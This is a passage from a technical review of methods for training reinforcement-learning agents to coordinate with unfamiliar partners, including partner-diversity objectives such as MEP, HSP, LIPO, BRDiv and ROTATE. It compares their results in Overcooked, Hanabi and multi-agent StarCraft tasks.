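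FCP fails when different seeds lead to the same behaviour. *Adaptive Coordination in Social Embodied Rearrangement* found this in simulated household tasks where, for example, most agents in a population always reached for the bowl when setting a table. An ego agent trained with them could not adapt to a partner that tended to fetch the fruit. The paper's method uses a single network that can act as several partners, depending on a code it receives. A second network predicts the code from the sequence of states, and the partners earn a bonus when the prediction is correct. With unseen partners, the resulting ego agent succeeded 35% more often than one whose training partners had all learned together in random pairings.

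Strouse and colleagues also warn that more complex games might need an unrealistically large number of seeds.

### Paying partners to be unpredictable

Maximum Entropy Population-based training (MEP), from Zhao, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, gives partners a bonus for doing what the rest of the population seldom does. It first averages the n partners' action probabilities in the current state:

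π̄(a | s) = (1/n) Σᵢ πᵢ(a | s).

A partner that takes action a then receives r(s, a) − α log π̄(a | s), where r is the ordinary reward. The second term is a bonus that is large when the average partner would rarely take that action. Its expected value is the entropy of the average policy, H(π̄). The computation grows in proportion to n, while TrajeDi's grows in proportion to n².

The entropy of the average policy splits exactly into two parts:

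H(π̄) = (1/n) Σᵢ H(πᵢ) + JSD(π₁, …, πₙ).

The last term is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the partners' action probabilities in a single state, which is essentially TrajeDi with γ = 0. The other term rewards each partner's own randomness, whereas TrajeDi favours predictable partners. Population entropy can therefore be high even when the partners are identical. If one partner always goes left and another always goes right, the entropy of their average policy is 0.693 nats, and two identical partners who each choose by tossing a fair coin get the same score.

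Zhao and colleagues' measurements suggest that this can happen. In the Counter Circuit kitchen, raising α from 0 to 0.05 raised the population entropy from 0.988 to 1.791. Choosing uniformly among the game's six actions gives an entropy of log 6, or 1.792, so the partners' average policy was almost uniformly random. Differences between five partners can contribute at most log 5, or 1.609, so at least some of that randomness lay within individual partners. Weighting entropy as heavily as α = 0.05 may have kept them from learning to cook.

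With better-chosen weights and only five partners, MEP beat both TrajeDi with five and FCP with ten in all five kitchens when Zhao and colleagues tested the agents with an imitation of human players. With real people, it had the highest average score, about the same as pairs of humans. Part of the improvement came from a separate change, which makes the ego agent practise more often with the partners it has difficulty working with. Removing either that change or the entropy bonus lowered the scores.

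### Partners with other goals

FCP, MEP and TrajeDi all train partners to earn the game's own reward, but people may want something else. In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023) built a kitchen called Distant Tomato where this causes a failure. Cooks can make soup from three onions or three tomatoes, but the tomatoes are further away. Every partner in the FCP population learned to cook only onion soup. When the ego agent trained with them met a partner filling a pot with tomatoes, it added onions and ruined the soup.

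The remedy, Hidden-Utility Self-Play (HSP), gives each partner a private reward:

R_w(s, a₁, a₂) = Σₖ wₖ φₖ(s, a₁, a₂).

Each φₖ records whether a certain event has just happened, such as someone picking up a tomato or serving a soup, and the weights wₖ are random. A partner with a large weight on tomatoes will fetch tomatoes even when onions would score more. Each partner trains with a companion that cannot see the private reward and tries to maximise the real score. HSP trains many such partners and keeps those whose event counts differ most. The final population has 36 members, half of them trained with MEP on the ordinary reward. Skipping the selection step increased the population to 54 but clearly lowered scores in two of three kitchens, because many of the extra partners were near-duplicates.

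Yu and colleagues prove that every fixed policy is optimal under some private reward. This result is weaker than it sounds, because a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal. In practice, the list of events, which someone who knows the game has to write, determines which biases the partners can have.

HSP's gains are large where partners' preferences matter. With a scripted partner that only puts tomatoes in the pot, the HSP agent scored 278 in Distant Tomato, while the FCP, MEP and TrajeDi agents scored between 16 and 23. Yu and colleagues made sure that the scripts differed from all the training partners, but a preference for tomatoes is the kind of bias that random event weights produce, so the test favored HSP. The trial with 60 volunteers, divided among five kitchens, is better evidence. In Distant Tomato, the HSP agent added a tomato to a partly filled tomato pot 1.41 times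 per game on average, while the other agents never did this. With people who preferred onions, it scored almost as well as FCP (340 against 344). In the simpler onion-only kitchens, which leave less room for personal preference, all the methods did about equally well with people.

*Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings* deals with a milder difference in goals, since all the agents want to deliver soups and differ only in their reward shaping. Each of its ten voting agents learned with its own set of six weights, between 0 and 10, for things like picking up a dish or standing near a pot. Besides drawing the weights at random, the paper tries a stratified grid, which divides each weight's range into ten bands and uses every band once, and a small neural network that predicts which of 1,000 random sets will score best. These are the average scores with unseen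 partners in three kitchens:

| Method | Random3 | Random0_Medium | Unident_S |
|---|---|---|---|
| One TrajeDi agent | 20.6 | 15.0 | 22.5 |
| One HSP agent | 26.8 | 14.8 | 24.9 |
| Ten TrajeDi agents voting, same rewards | 67.4 | 36.2 | 35.8 |
| Ten voting, random weights | 85.6 | 49.3 | 54.2 |
| Ten voting, stratified grid | 131.4 | 58.7 | 69.7 |
| Ten voting, predicted scores | 123.2 | 59.3 | 78.5 |

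The best choice of weights scored 64% to 119% higher than ordinary TrajeDi agents that also voted, depending on the kitchen. Voting itself also helped a lot, more than tripling the score in Random3. HSP had only one agent, so its low scores aren't evidence that hidden goals are less useful than varied shaping. The test partners had also learned with randomly chosen weights, so they varied in the same way as the training partners. Random weights had the widest spread but never scored as well as the grid or the predictor, so spreading the rewards as widely as possible isn't the best approach. The method also takes a lot of compute, since it needs ten complete populations.

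### Closing off parts of the game

Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, keep the game's reward but penalise partners for approaching certain states. Their method is called State-Blocked Coordination (SBC). If the blocked states are s̃₁, …, s̃ₖ, a partner that moves to state s′ receives

r − α Σⱼ 1 / (‖s′ − s̃ⱼ‖ + ε),

where ‖s′ − s̃ⱼ‖ is the distance between the two states and ε is a small constant that avoids division by zero. A partner who can't use the northern corridor learns to do the job by the southern one. One network learns all these detours, because it receives the list of blocked states as an input, so there is no need to train a separate population. The ego agent never sees the list. It spends half its episodes with copies of itself and half with the detour-taking partners, and earns the ordinary reward with both.

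Blocking the only supply of plates would produce a useless partner. SBC therefore estimates ΔV, the drop in expected return when a state is off limits, and picks states to block with probability proportional to exp(−β ΔV). β rises from 0 to 1 during training, so early partners face all kinds of obstacles and later ones mostly avoid those that severely reduce the return. In Counter Circuit, choosing states uniformly lowered the cross-play score from 168 to 119, and removing the partners trained to take detours lowered it to 38.

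The clearest success came in a game where four agents start together and must reach four different goals. There are 24 ways to divide the goals among them, and any one works if everybody follows it. SBC scored 982 in self-play and 957 in cross-play. FCP had the next-best cross-play score, 236, despite scoring 987 in self-play. The differences in Overcooked were smaller but consistent:

| Cross-play score | Self-play training | FCP | MEP | SBC |
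|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter Circuit | 32 | 107 | 83 | 168 |
| Coordination Ring | 41 | 166 | 143 | 316 |
| Cramped Room | 187 | 227 | 205 | 256 |
| Forced Coordination | 10 | 140 | 43 | 160 |

In a study with 40 people, SBC also scored highest in all five kitchens, and its agents collided with their human partners least often per delivery. Kang and colleagues tuned SBC separately for each environment but ran earlier methods from those methods' official code, which may have widened SBC's lead. One competing method, which trains across many environments, used a hundred times as many training steps as SBC and still did worse in every kitchen in the table.

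FCP's lead over MEP in this table contradicts Zhao and colleagues' results. Yu and colleagues gave both methods 36 partners and found MEP ahead in Counter Circuit when the agents played with an imitation of human players. In one of the two roles, MEP scored 109, FCP 96 and TrajeDi 60. These studies used different test partners and implementations, so I would not conclude much from the ranking of the older methods.

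SBC's partners mostly differ in where they walk. This suits Overcooked, where getting into unfamiliar states is a large part of the problem. It would be less obviously useful in Hanabi, where partners disagree about what a hint means and don't move around a map.

### From different behaviour to incompatibility

Another approach chooses partners that need different teammates, regardless of how differently the partners themselves behave. Suppose two players score 1 point if they end up at the same landmark, either the station or the library. Partner N goes to the station by the northern road, partner S goes to the station by the southern road, and partner L goes to the library. The trajectories of N and S have nothing in common, but an ego agent that always goes to the station works perfectly with both. Training with only these two will never teach it to go to the library, which it must do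 to score with L. *Generating Teammates for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents via Best-Response Diversity* uses a similar example, and calls differences between partners superficial when the same best response suits both.

Scores can prove that two partners differ, whereas different trajectories can't prove that they are incompatible. Take two policies P and P′ and pair each with the same third player C. Let d be the share of probability on which their trajectories fail to overlap, from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for completely separate ones. If returns lie between 0 and M, then

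|J(P, C) − J(P′, C)| ≤ d · M,

because the overlapping part contributes equally to both scores. Policies that choose the same action with probability at least 1 − ε at each of T steps have d ≤ Tε. Nearly identical policies must therefore score nearly alike with any third player, and a gap of 60 points on a 100-point scale proves that at least 60% of the probability has moved to other trajectories. The inequality doesn't work in reverse. N and S have d = 1, the largest possible value, and exactly the same score with an ego agent at the station. "Nearly identical" does have to be strict in a long game, since over 400 steps an ε of just 0.001 allows d to reach 0.4.

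LIPO, by Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul (2023), builds on this reasoning. As *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (2025) describes it, LIPO trains several teams at once to score well among themselves and badly with each other. For team A and one other team B, the core of the objective is

J(A₁, A₂) − λ · ½[J(A₁, B₂) + J(B₁, A₂)],

where λ sets the importance of failing with the other team. Training all the teams at once can make learning unstable, since each team is trying to be incompatible with others that keep changing.

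BRDiv, short for Best-Response Diversity, trains each partner together with its own best response. Let Cᵢⱼ be the return when partner i plays with the best response to partner j. The method maximises

Σᵢ Cᵢᵢ + Σᵢ≠ⱼ (Cᵢᵢ − Cᵢⱼ) + Σᵢ≠ⱼ (Cᵢᵢ − Cⱼᵢ).

The first sum keeps every partner competent with its own best response. The others reward the drop in return when partners and best responses are mismatched. For the landmark game, the totals are:

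| Partners | TrajeDi (γ = 1) | Return when mismatched | BRDiv |
|---|---|---|---|
| N and S, both to the station | log 2 | 1 | 2 |
| N and L, station and library | log 2 | 0 | 6 |

TrajeDi does not distinguish between these populations, while BRDiv strongly favors the one that teaches the ego agent about both landmarks. However, BRDiv needs n² kinds of episode for n partners, one for every combination of partner and best response.

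In a larger version of the landmark game, with four corners on a five-by-five grid, and in Level-Based Foraging, ego agents trained with BRDiv partners clearly outperformed those trained with TrajeDi partners. None of the five values of γ tested fixed this. Some TrajeDi runs produced incompatible partners by chance. Across methods, the BRDiv value of a population correlated with the ego agent's later returns at 0.77 in the grid game and 0.80 in foraging. In Hanabi, though, *Behavioral Differences is the Key of Ad-hoc Team Cooperation in Multiplayer Games* (2023) found that the more two agents differed in behaviour, the worse they tended to play together. Behavioural difference may therefore be a reasonable stand-in for incompatibility in games where actions double as signals.

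BRDiv did worse than its rivals in a cooking game when the test partners could do only part of the job, such as preparing ingredients. Its objective requires competent partners, so the ego agent gets little practice with poor ones, which FCP provides with little extra computation by including earlier checkpoints of its partners. Superficial differences between partners can also be useful. SBC's partners take detours that often need the same basic response, but they lead the ego agent into states it would otherwise never see. Removing all such partners might therefore fail to fix the ego agent's actual weakness in Overcooked.

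Penalising cross-play can even favour a population that misses part of the game. *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* (2023) gives a version of the corner game in which an ego agent needs to know all four corners. With four partners who each go to a different corner, LIPO's objective is 36 − 48α, where α is the weight on cross-play. With two partners at one corner and two at another, it is 40 − 40α. The second population scores higher for every positive α, although it leaves two corners out. This is because the four-corner population has a lower self-play return and more total cross-play, even though partners who share a corner in the second population work with each other.

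### Sabotage

A partner can also achieve low cross-play by deliberately failing. For example, suppose a cook's training companion always turns left on the first move. The cook could learn to work normally if the other player turns left, and otherwise block the corridor for the rest of the game. Its self-play score would be perfect and its score with every other team close to zero, so it would rank highly under LIPO or BRDiv. But the ego agent would learn nothing useful from this partner except to turn left first. The score gap proves that the cook's behaviour changes the outcome, but not that the cook has a different way of cooking.

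Cui, Lupu and colleagues introduced ADVERSITY in *Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi*, and *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* presents CoMeDi. Both methods try to stop partners from working out whom they are playing with. ADVERSITY is for turn-based games in which everyone sees every action. It applies the penalty for compatibility to imagined moves, so that a partner sees much the same things whether training rewards or penalises cooperation.

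CoMeDi mixes the two kinds of play within some episodes. A partner starts with a player from another team, then at a random moment its own companion replaces that player, and the partner earns reward for doing well from there. A partner that blocks the corridor after a strange opening now loses points, because its companion may be about to arrive. CoMeDi also trains its partners one at a time and freezes the earlier ones, which *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* describes as more stable than LIPO's simultaneous training.

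Neither repair is complete. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) points out that sabotage can occur even in a game with only one observation, where strangers already look the same as companions. For instance, a player might have two moves that both earn 1 with its companion, but with a stranger one earns 0.5 and the other earns nothing. An objective that penalises cross-play picks the move that earns nothing, and making strangers look like companions does not change that choice. The paper instead lets a partner lower its cross-play score only if doing so improves its self-play score. This rules out the needless harm in the example and still allows partners to differ where the game forces a choice.

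### Finding the ego agent's weak points

All these methods can finish generating partners before the ego agent has learned anything, or at least without considering what it finds hard. *Learning to Coordinate with Anyone* (2023) criticises earlier work for separating partner generation from ego agent training, and presents Macop, a method for partners that arrive in sequence. In *ROTATE*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025) combine the two by repeatedly training a new teammate to expose the current ego agent's weaknesses, then training the ego agent to cope with that teammate.

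The measure of weakness is cooperative regret. If V(s | π, b) is the expected return from state s when teammate π plays with b, the regret of the ego agent is

V(s | π, best response to π) − V(s | π, ego agent).

A teammate that no partner can work with causes no regret, because even the best response to it earns nothing. The search therefore favours teammates that some partner could work well with but the ego agent can't. Maximising regret only from the start of an episode encourages sabotage again, because a teammate can raise regret by ruining the game whenever it recognises the ego agent.

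ROTATE instead adds up regret over all the states that the teammate and the ego agent reach together. It also lets the best response take over from some of those states and rewards the teammate for cooperating from then on. This resembles CoMeDi's repair and, like it, can't help in a one-move game, where there is no later move at which to take over.

Wang and colleagues tested ROTATE in Level-Based Foraging and the five standard Overcooked kitchens, with 9 to 13 unseen partners per task. It significantly beat every other method in five of the six tasks. CoMeDi and FCP came next, and BRDiv did comparatively poorly, even though some of the test partners came from BRDiv. Some of ROTATE's advantage may come from extra training, because the other methods that generate partners were difficult to run for as long and were given roughly their original training budgets.

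A comparison within ROTATE avoids that problem. Measuring regret at every state led to higher scores than measuring it only at the start in five of the six tasks. The exception was Asymmetric Advantages, a kitchen where each cook can work alone and a saboteur can do little damage. This pattern is good evidence that preventing sabotage matters. ROTATE also stores every teammate it generates and keeps training with all of them. Dropping the old teammates lowered scores in the same five tasks.

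### Choosing between them

The table sets out what each method counts as variety, what it costs, and how it is most likely to fail.

| Method | What counts as variety | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrajeDi | Different trajectories | Comparing all pairs of partners | Differences that don't matter to a teammate |
| FCP | Different seeds and levels of skill | Many self-play runs | All seeds learn the same behaviour |
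| MEP | Entropy of the average policy | Low, proportional to the number of partners | Random partners pass for varied ones |
| HSP | Different private goals | Many training runs and a hand-written list of events | Tastes that aren't on the list |
| Diverse reward shapings | Different smaller rewards along the way | A complete population for each set of weights | Partners who differ in other ways |
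| SBC | Different states to avoid | One extra policy, plus tuning for each game | Probably conventions that don't depend on where players go |
| LIPO and BRDiv | Low returns between mismatched partners | Playing many or all combinations | Sabotage, and too little practice with weak partners |
| ADVERSITY and CoMeDi | Low cross-play without recognising strangers | Extra imagined or mixed play | Needless harm that requires no recognition |
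| ROTATE | The ego agent's regret in each state | A new teammate and best response every round | Forgetting, if old teammates are no longer available |

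## When teammates differ in abilities and roles

TrajeDi, FCP and MEP generate partners that behave differently but have the same abilities. A cook who prefers the northern route could swap places with one who prefers the southern route without harming the team. A robot arm and a factory worker could not swap places, because the arm can lift loads that are too heavy for the worker, and the worker can do fiddly jobs that the arm can't.

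Researchers call a team heterogeneous whether its members differ in habits or in abilities, but the two differences cause different problems. When partners differ only in habits, copies of the ego agent can stand in for them, as long as the copies vary enough. When partners differ in abilities, a copy may be learning the wrong job. Xue, Wang and colleagues, in *Heterogeneous Multi-agent Zero-Shot Coordination by Coevolution*, distinguish two degrees of difference in ability: teammates can have different advantages, meaning that one does a job faster, or different skills, meaning that only one can do it at all.

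### Copies in a divided kitchen

In Overcooked's Forced Coordination kitchen, a counter separates the two cooks. The cook on the left can reach the onions and dishes, and the cook on the right can reach the pots and the serving counter. Neither can make soup alone, so the left cook has to pass the onions and dishes across.

In self-play with copies, one policy plays both sides and has to learn both jobs. If the designer only needs an agent for the left side, half of the policy's experience goes into a job it will never do. This ego agent only meets its training partners on the right side, so differences in how they play the left side don't affect it. TrajeDi could still count two partners as varied because they pass onions differently on the left, even if they cook and serve in exactly the same way on the right.

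Sharing one policy can also prevent a team from achieving the best possible score. Suppose n players each choose to fetch or to cook, and the team scores 1 only if the first half fetch and the second half cook. Separate policies can score 1 every time. A shared policy that can't tell which player it is controlling does best by choosing at random, which scores (½)ⁿ on average, or 1/4 for two players and 1/1,024 for ten. *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that sharing can make the result exponentially worse as the number of agents grows. Some teams can't share a policy at all because, as *Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out, sharing requires agents to have the same possible observations and actions.

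In Overcooked, a policy can see which side of the counter it is on, so one network could in principle learn both jobs. Xue and colleagues tested whether it does so in practice by comparing self-play with V-MAZE, their name for two policies that learn together but always keep their own roles. V-MAZE earned more reward during training in four heterogeneous kitchens and in two versions of a puzzle where one player fills cells in rows and the other in columns. In Cramped Room, where both cooks have the same abilities, the two methods did about equally well. When they restricted one cook in that room to handling onions, V-MAZE earned more. Because only the cooks' skills changed, this comparison isolates their effect. In another kitchen, they also gave self-play a larger network and almost three times as many rounds of training, but it still earned less than V-MAZE.

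Other results make the disadvantage look less fundamental. In *Beyond Partner Diversity*, Sheng and Paleja (2026) report that self-play averaged 287.8 over 12 training runs in a two-player Forced Coordination kitchen, while a method designed for heterogeneous agents averaged 288.8. In the Asymmetric Advantages kitchen, where each cook is closer to different things, self-play led 596.0 to 540.8. One network can evidently learn both jobs under some conditions, so training with copies makes heterogeneous tasks harder but doesn't guarantee failure. All these figures come from agents playing with familiar partners.

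### How MAZE works

V-MAZE is the simplest version of a method called MAZE, short for Multi-Agent Zero-shot coordination by coEvolution. MAZE keeps a population of five agents and a separate population of five partners, and never swaps their roles. All ten policies start untrained. Each generation of training then has three stages:

1. Pairing: each agent gets a random partner from the other population, so it meets different partners as training goes on.
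2. Updating: each pair plays together, and both policies learn by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm that limits how far a policy can move in one update.
3. Selection: the agents go straight into the next generation. The partners go into an archive of up to 20 past partners, from which MAZE chooses five for the next generation.

During updating, each policy tries to maximise the expected value of

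Σₜ [ R(sₜ, aₜ) + α · JSD(sₜ) ],

where R is the team's reward for joint action aₜ in state sₜ, and JSD(sₜ) is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the action probabilities of the five policies in one population. MAZE compares agents only with agents and partners only with partners. The weight α is small, at 0.04 in Forced Coordination and 0.01 elsewhere.

The archive measures variety differently, representing each partner by its scores with the five current agents. Suppose one partner scores (100, 100, 20, 20, 0) and another scores (100, 95, 20, 25, 0). Their vectors are only about 7 points apart, so if the designer has set the threshold at 10, the archive keeps one of the two at random. It also keeps a partner with scores of (0, 20, 100, 100, 20), which is far from both. When the archive is full, MAZE deletes the oldest member. It then sorts the archive into five clusters of similar vectors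 and draws one good partner from each. This can return half-trained partners to the population, which gives the agents practice with less skilled teammates but requires past partners to stay available.

MAZE distinguishes partners by their scores with five agents, so it cannot tell apart two partners who score zero with all five, even if they would need opposite responses.

Training produces five agents. The designer can use them as an ensemble, in which all five vote on every action, or test each one with the archived partners and deploy the one with the highest average score. Voting worked better, with an average rank of 1.69 over 16 combinations of kitchen and test partner, compared with 3.00 for the selected agent. It almost matched the agent that turned out to be best with each test partner (1.56), which the designer could not have identified beforehand.

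### MAZE with unseen partners

Xue and colleagues tested MAZE in the Cramped Room with unequal skills, in Forced Coordination and in two versions of Asymmetric Advantages, the second of which gives each cook a larger advantage. Every population-based method had five partners or self-play runs, compared with 32 runs in the original FCP. The table shows average scores with an imitation of human players and with unseen self-play agents. MAZE-T is MAZE with TrajeDi's trajectory-based diversity term in place of the action-based one.

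| Kitchen and test partner | Self-play | TrajeDi | FCP | MEP | MAZE-T | MAZE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal Cramped Room, human imitation | 61 | 81 | 101 | 90 | 113 | 119 |
| Unequal Cramped Room, self-play agent | 40 | 88 | 122 | 86 | 110 | 98 |
| Asymmetric Advantages, human imitation | 39 | 50 | 38 | 92 | 101 | 112 |
| Asymmetric Advantages, self-play agent | 173 | 181 | 171 | 190 | 165 | 143 |
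| Asymmetric Advantages 2, human imitation | 39 | 48 | 56 | 79 | 99 | 112 |
| Asymmetric Advantages 2, self-play agent | 52 | 101 | 121 | 108 | 136 | 131 |
| Forced Coordination, human imitation | 21 | 25 | 27 | 29 | 28 | 25 |
| Forced Coordination, self-play agent | 75 | 81 | 80 | 82 | 144 | 147 |

With the human imitation, MAZE scored highest in three kitchens. The exception was Forced Coordination, where MAZE should have had the clearest advantage because the division of labour is strictest. All the methods scored below 30 there, and none differed significantly from MAZE. When paired with self-play agents in Asymmetric Advantages, MAZE scored lower than every other method. Its largest leads came with partners from a separate MAZE run, such as 381 points against TrajeDi's 171 in the second version of Asymmetric Advantages, but that test favours MAZE because the partners learned by the same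 method. Eight people also played Asymmetric Advantages with the MAZE, MEP and FCP agents and scored highest with MAZE, though the sample is too small to support a firm conclusion.

Removing parts of MAZE showed that the diversity term improved results only when combined with random pairing. This makes sense, since an agent that always plays with the same partner gains nothing from variety among the others. Among five versions of the method, V-MAZE, which lacks the diversity term, random pairing and the archive, had an average rank of 3.88 (lower is better). Adding only the diversity term gave 3.94, and adding only random pairing gave 3.31. Adding both gave 2.50, and adding the archive as well gave 1.38.

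It is less clear how much partner variety matters once each role has its own policy. In *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team*, LeRoy and Kolb (2025) trained teams of two observers, which spot moving targets, and two drones, which chase them. Four policies that learned together, one for each team member, averaged 125 points. When a policy from a different learning algorithm replaced one member, the average was 129, so the unfamiliar teammate did no visible harm. Agents that had trained with a rotating set of partners averaged 175 with the unfamiliar teammate, but the standard deviations exceeded 150 and the difference wasn't significant. The 35% advantage could still be real, although the rotation used three times as much training in total. When the two drones shared one policy and the two observers shared another, the team barely learned the game, so sharing a policy can hurt learning even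 among teammates with the same abilities.

When roles are strict, an unseen teammate may have fewer ways to surprise the ego agent. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) found that in Forced Coordination, a plain best response to a population beat two methods that try to identify the partner's strategy and adapt to it. It suggests that keeping precisely to one's role matters more there than adapting to a wide range of partners.

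### Does the diversity measure matter?

MAZE and MAZE-T differ only in their diversity term, and they performed about the same. MAZE scored higher in 9 of the 16 combinations and MAZE-T in 7, with average ranks of 1.56 and 1.69. TrajeDi, which uses the same diversity measure as MAZE-T, scored lower than MAZE-T in 14 of the 16. With the human imitation in the second version of Asymmetric Advantages, for example, TrajeDi scored 48, MAZE-T 99 and MAZE 112.

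Some of that improvement, but not all, comes from voting among the five agents that MAZE deploys together. When paired with the human imitation, MAZE's individual agents averaged between 96 and 101 in the three kitchens other than Forced Coordination, well above TrajeDi's 48 to 81. Separate roles, changing partners and the archive therefore seem to have mattered more than the choice of measure.

The two measures may not be interchangeable in general. Both cooks see the whole kitchen, so past observations matter less than they would in Hanabi, which Xue and colleagues list as future work. In both versions, the archive also selects partners by their scores, which probably compensates for some weaknesses of either diversity term. For a fully visible task with fixed roles, a designer could reasonably start with the action-based measure, which takes less computation, and focus on pairing and selection.

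### Several agents and several strangers

In larger teams, a designer may control more than one member. Wang, Durugkar and colleagues (2024), in *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork*, give the example of a warehouse where lifting a box takes three robots, which may come from two companies. In their formulation, the designer controls N of a team's M members and unfamiliar agents fill the other M − N places. Both N and the unfamiliar agents can change from one episode to the next. The aim is to maximise the average return over all the teams that might form. The formulation includes ordinary ad hoc teamwork (N = 1) and ordinary cooperative training (N = M) as special cases.

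The obvious shortcut is to train one agent to work with strangers and then copy it into every place that the designer controls. A small game shows how this fails. Three players each choose 0 or 1, and the team wins if exactly one of them chooses 1. Strangers choose 1 with probability 1/3. If the designer controls one player, who chooses 1 with probability p, the chance of winning is

p · (2/3)² + (1 − p) · 2 · (1/3) · (2/3) = 4/9,

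whatever p is. Training one agent with two strangers therefore teaches it nothing about which number to choose. If the designer controls two copies of that agent, the chance of winning is (1 − p)(1/3 + p), which is at most 4/9. But if one controlled player always chooses 0 and the other always chooses 1, the team wins whenever the stranger chooses 0, with probability 2/3. In an experiment with a maximum expected return of 50 for two controlled players, copies averaged 22.5 and players trained for the larger problem averaged 48.9. All three players have the same abilities, but the team still needs them to take different roles.

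The score of 48.9 came from Policy Optimization with Agent Modelling (POAM). One network turns an agent's own observations and actions into a short list of numbers that describes the current team. During training, it learns to produce lists that help predict what the other members see and do. The agent's policy uses the list together with the agent's latest observation. All the controlled agents share one policy network, but each also receives its own player number, so they can take different roles. A separate network estimates future returns, and it learns from the strangers' experience as well as the controlled agents'.

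Wang, Durugkar and colleagues tested POAM in Predator-Prey with three predators and in four StarCraft battles with three to ten allied units. The teammates used in training came from five learning algorithms. With teammates it had met in training, POAM outperformed an otherwise similar method without agent modelling in three of the five tasks. The two methods performed about equally in the two largest battles, which had eight and ten allies. Both methods did worse with new teammates from the same algorithms, and POAM was significantly better in the same three tasks.

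Larger teams may lose less performance when their members come from different training runs. In the battle of five units against six, teams trained together typically scored 17 to 19 points out of 20, while mixed teams averaged about 10. With ten units against eleven, teams trained together scored 19 to 20 and mixed teams 17 to 18. Five units are also more heavily outnumbered than ten, so team size isn't the only difference. Still, two-player experiments could easily exaggerate how much an unfamiliar teammate hurts a large team of interchangeable members.

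Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *Shapley Machine*. Their method builds on POAM and uses Shapley values, which divide a group's payoff according to each member's contribution. It beat POAM in the three smaller tasks but only matched it in the battles with eight and ten allies. They describe this as a weakness in large teams, but there may also have been little room to improve on POAM. Neither paper tests members with different abilities, since all allied units are of one type. Wang, Durugkar and colleagues warn that POAM may do poorly when agents are heterogeneous or need sharply different roles.

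The proportion of unfamiliar teammates may matter more than the size of the team. Abderezaei, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Zero-Shot Coordination between Teams of Agents*, extended Overcooked to three and five players. Their method, N-XPlay, trains several copies of an agent alongside strangers drawn from a varied population. It did better on average than self-play with one stranger in a team of two, but in a team of five it did better only when at least three were strangers. With one stranger in five, self-play did better, since four familiar agents can often do the job without the fifth. Self-play also did well with any number of strangers in an open kitchen where everyone could work independently. The two-player results in favor of training with varied partners therefore extend to larger teams when those teams depend on their strangers, but not automatically.

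### Steering a team towards good habits

A population of partners can prepare the ego agent only for forms of teamwork that at least one of its members has learned. Sheng and Paleja built a three-player kitchen called Pipeline, where cooks have to pass items along a chain before the team earns any reward. Agents trained with two standard methods scored 68% and 63% below a simple hand-written passing routine. Adding variety among partners that never learned to pass would not help much.

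Their method, Influence-Based Team Steering (IBTS), first trains a pool of five teams with a bonus for actions that prompt a teammate to do something useful. It looks for the action expected to change the kitchen most, for example by moving an object or changing who holds it. For each teammate j, one network predicts the probability ωⱼ that j will take that action within the next four steps. Another predicts the same probability, qᵢⱼ, given what agent i has just done. In a team of n, agent i's bonus is

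1/(n − 1) · Σⱼ≠ᵢ max(qᵢⱼ − ωⱼ, 0).

Suppose a cook in a team of three puts an onion on a shared counter. If this raises one teammate's probability from 0.2 to 0.7 and leaves the other's unchanged, the unweighted bonus is 0.25. A second bonus, based on MEP, encourages the five teams to behave differently from one another.

In three-player Pipeline, the influence bonus raised the average score from 105 to 156. Rewarding cooks directly for handing items over lowered it to 48, and some teams passed objects back and forth without making soup. The influence bonus helped less in open kitchens. In three-player Cramped Room, plain self-play scored 504, while the best version with the bonus scored 453.

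IBTS then trains a network to recognise which of the five teams the last 20 steps of play most resemble. If pₜ(m) is the estimated resemblance to team m, and S(m) is that team's quality on a scale from 0 to 1, the current play has quality

Q(t) = Σₘ pₜ(m) · S(m).

The machine teammate earns a bonus when Q rises over the next ten steps. For example, if the probability that the current team resembles one of quality 0.9 rises from 0.3 to 0.6, and the remaining probability belongs to a team of quality 0.2, Q rises from 0.41 to 0.62.

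IBTS trains a specialist for each position in this way, then trains one final policy to imitate all of them. The final policy doesn't receive its position number, but it can see its surroundings. This is a compromise between copies and separate roles, because each specialist learns one job but the designer ends up with a single policy.

Sheng and Paleja recruited 30 people to play with IBTS, MEP and GAMMA, which uses a generative model to produce varied partners. Ten each played alone with a machine, and the other twenty formed ten teams of two people and one machine. Everyone played Forced Coordination, Pipeline and Asymmetric Advantages without talking, and the game advanced only after every player had chosen a move.

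With one person, IBTS scored significantly higher than MEP and GAMMA in Pipeline, at 251 points against 217 and 174. With two people, it scored significantly higher than both in Forced Coordination, at 479 against 435 and 423 (p = 0.035 for both). None of the other comparisons was significant, including three-player Pipeline, the kind of long passing chain that IBTS was designed for. With ten pairs of scores per comparison, the study could easily have missed moderate differences. It corrected for comparing IBTS with two other methods in each kitchen, but not for testing six kitchens.

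These results are early evidence that a machine can help two people at once, but they don't support predicting three-player results from two-player ones. When a second person joined, a different kitchen showed a clear benefit, even though the rules and the machine's training method stayed the same. With two people on the team, they have to coordinate with each other as well as with the machine. In the three-player games, participants trusted their human teammates more than any of the machines.

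## Training one agent to handle the whole partner population

Once the designer has a partner population, the ego agent trains with one member of it in each episode, and usually only the ego agent learns. How well it learns to work with the whole population depends heavily on how often each partner appears and on how the ego agent uses what it sees of the partner's behaviour.

### How often to practise with each partner

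If partner bᵢ appears in a share pᵢ of the episodes, the ego agent's policy a learns to maximise

Σᵢ pᵢ J(a, bᵢ).

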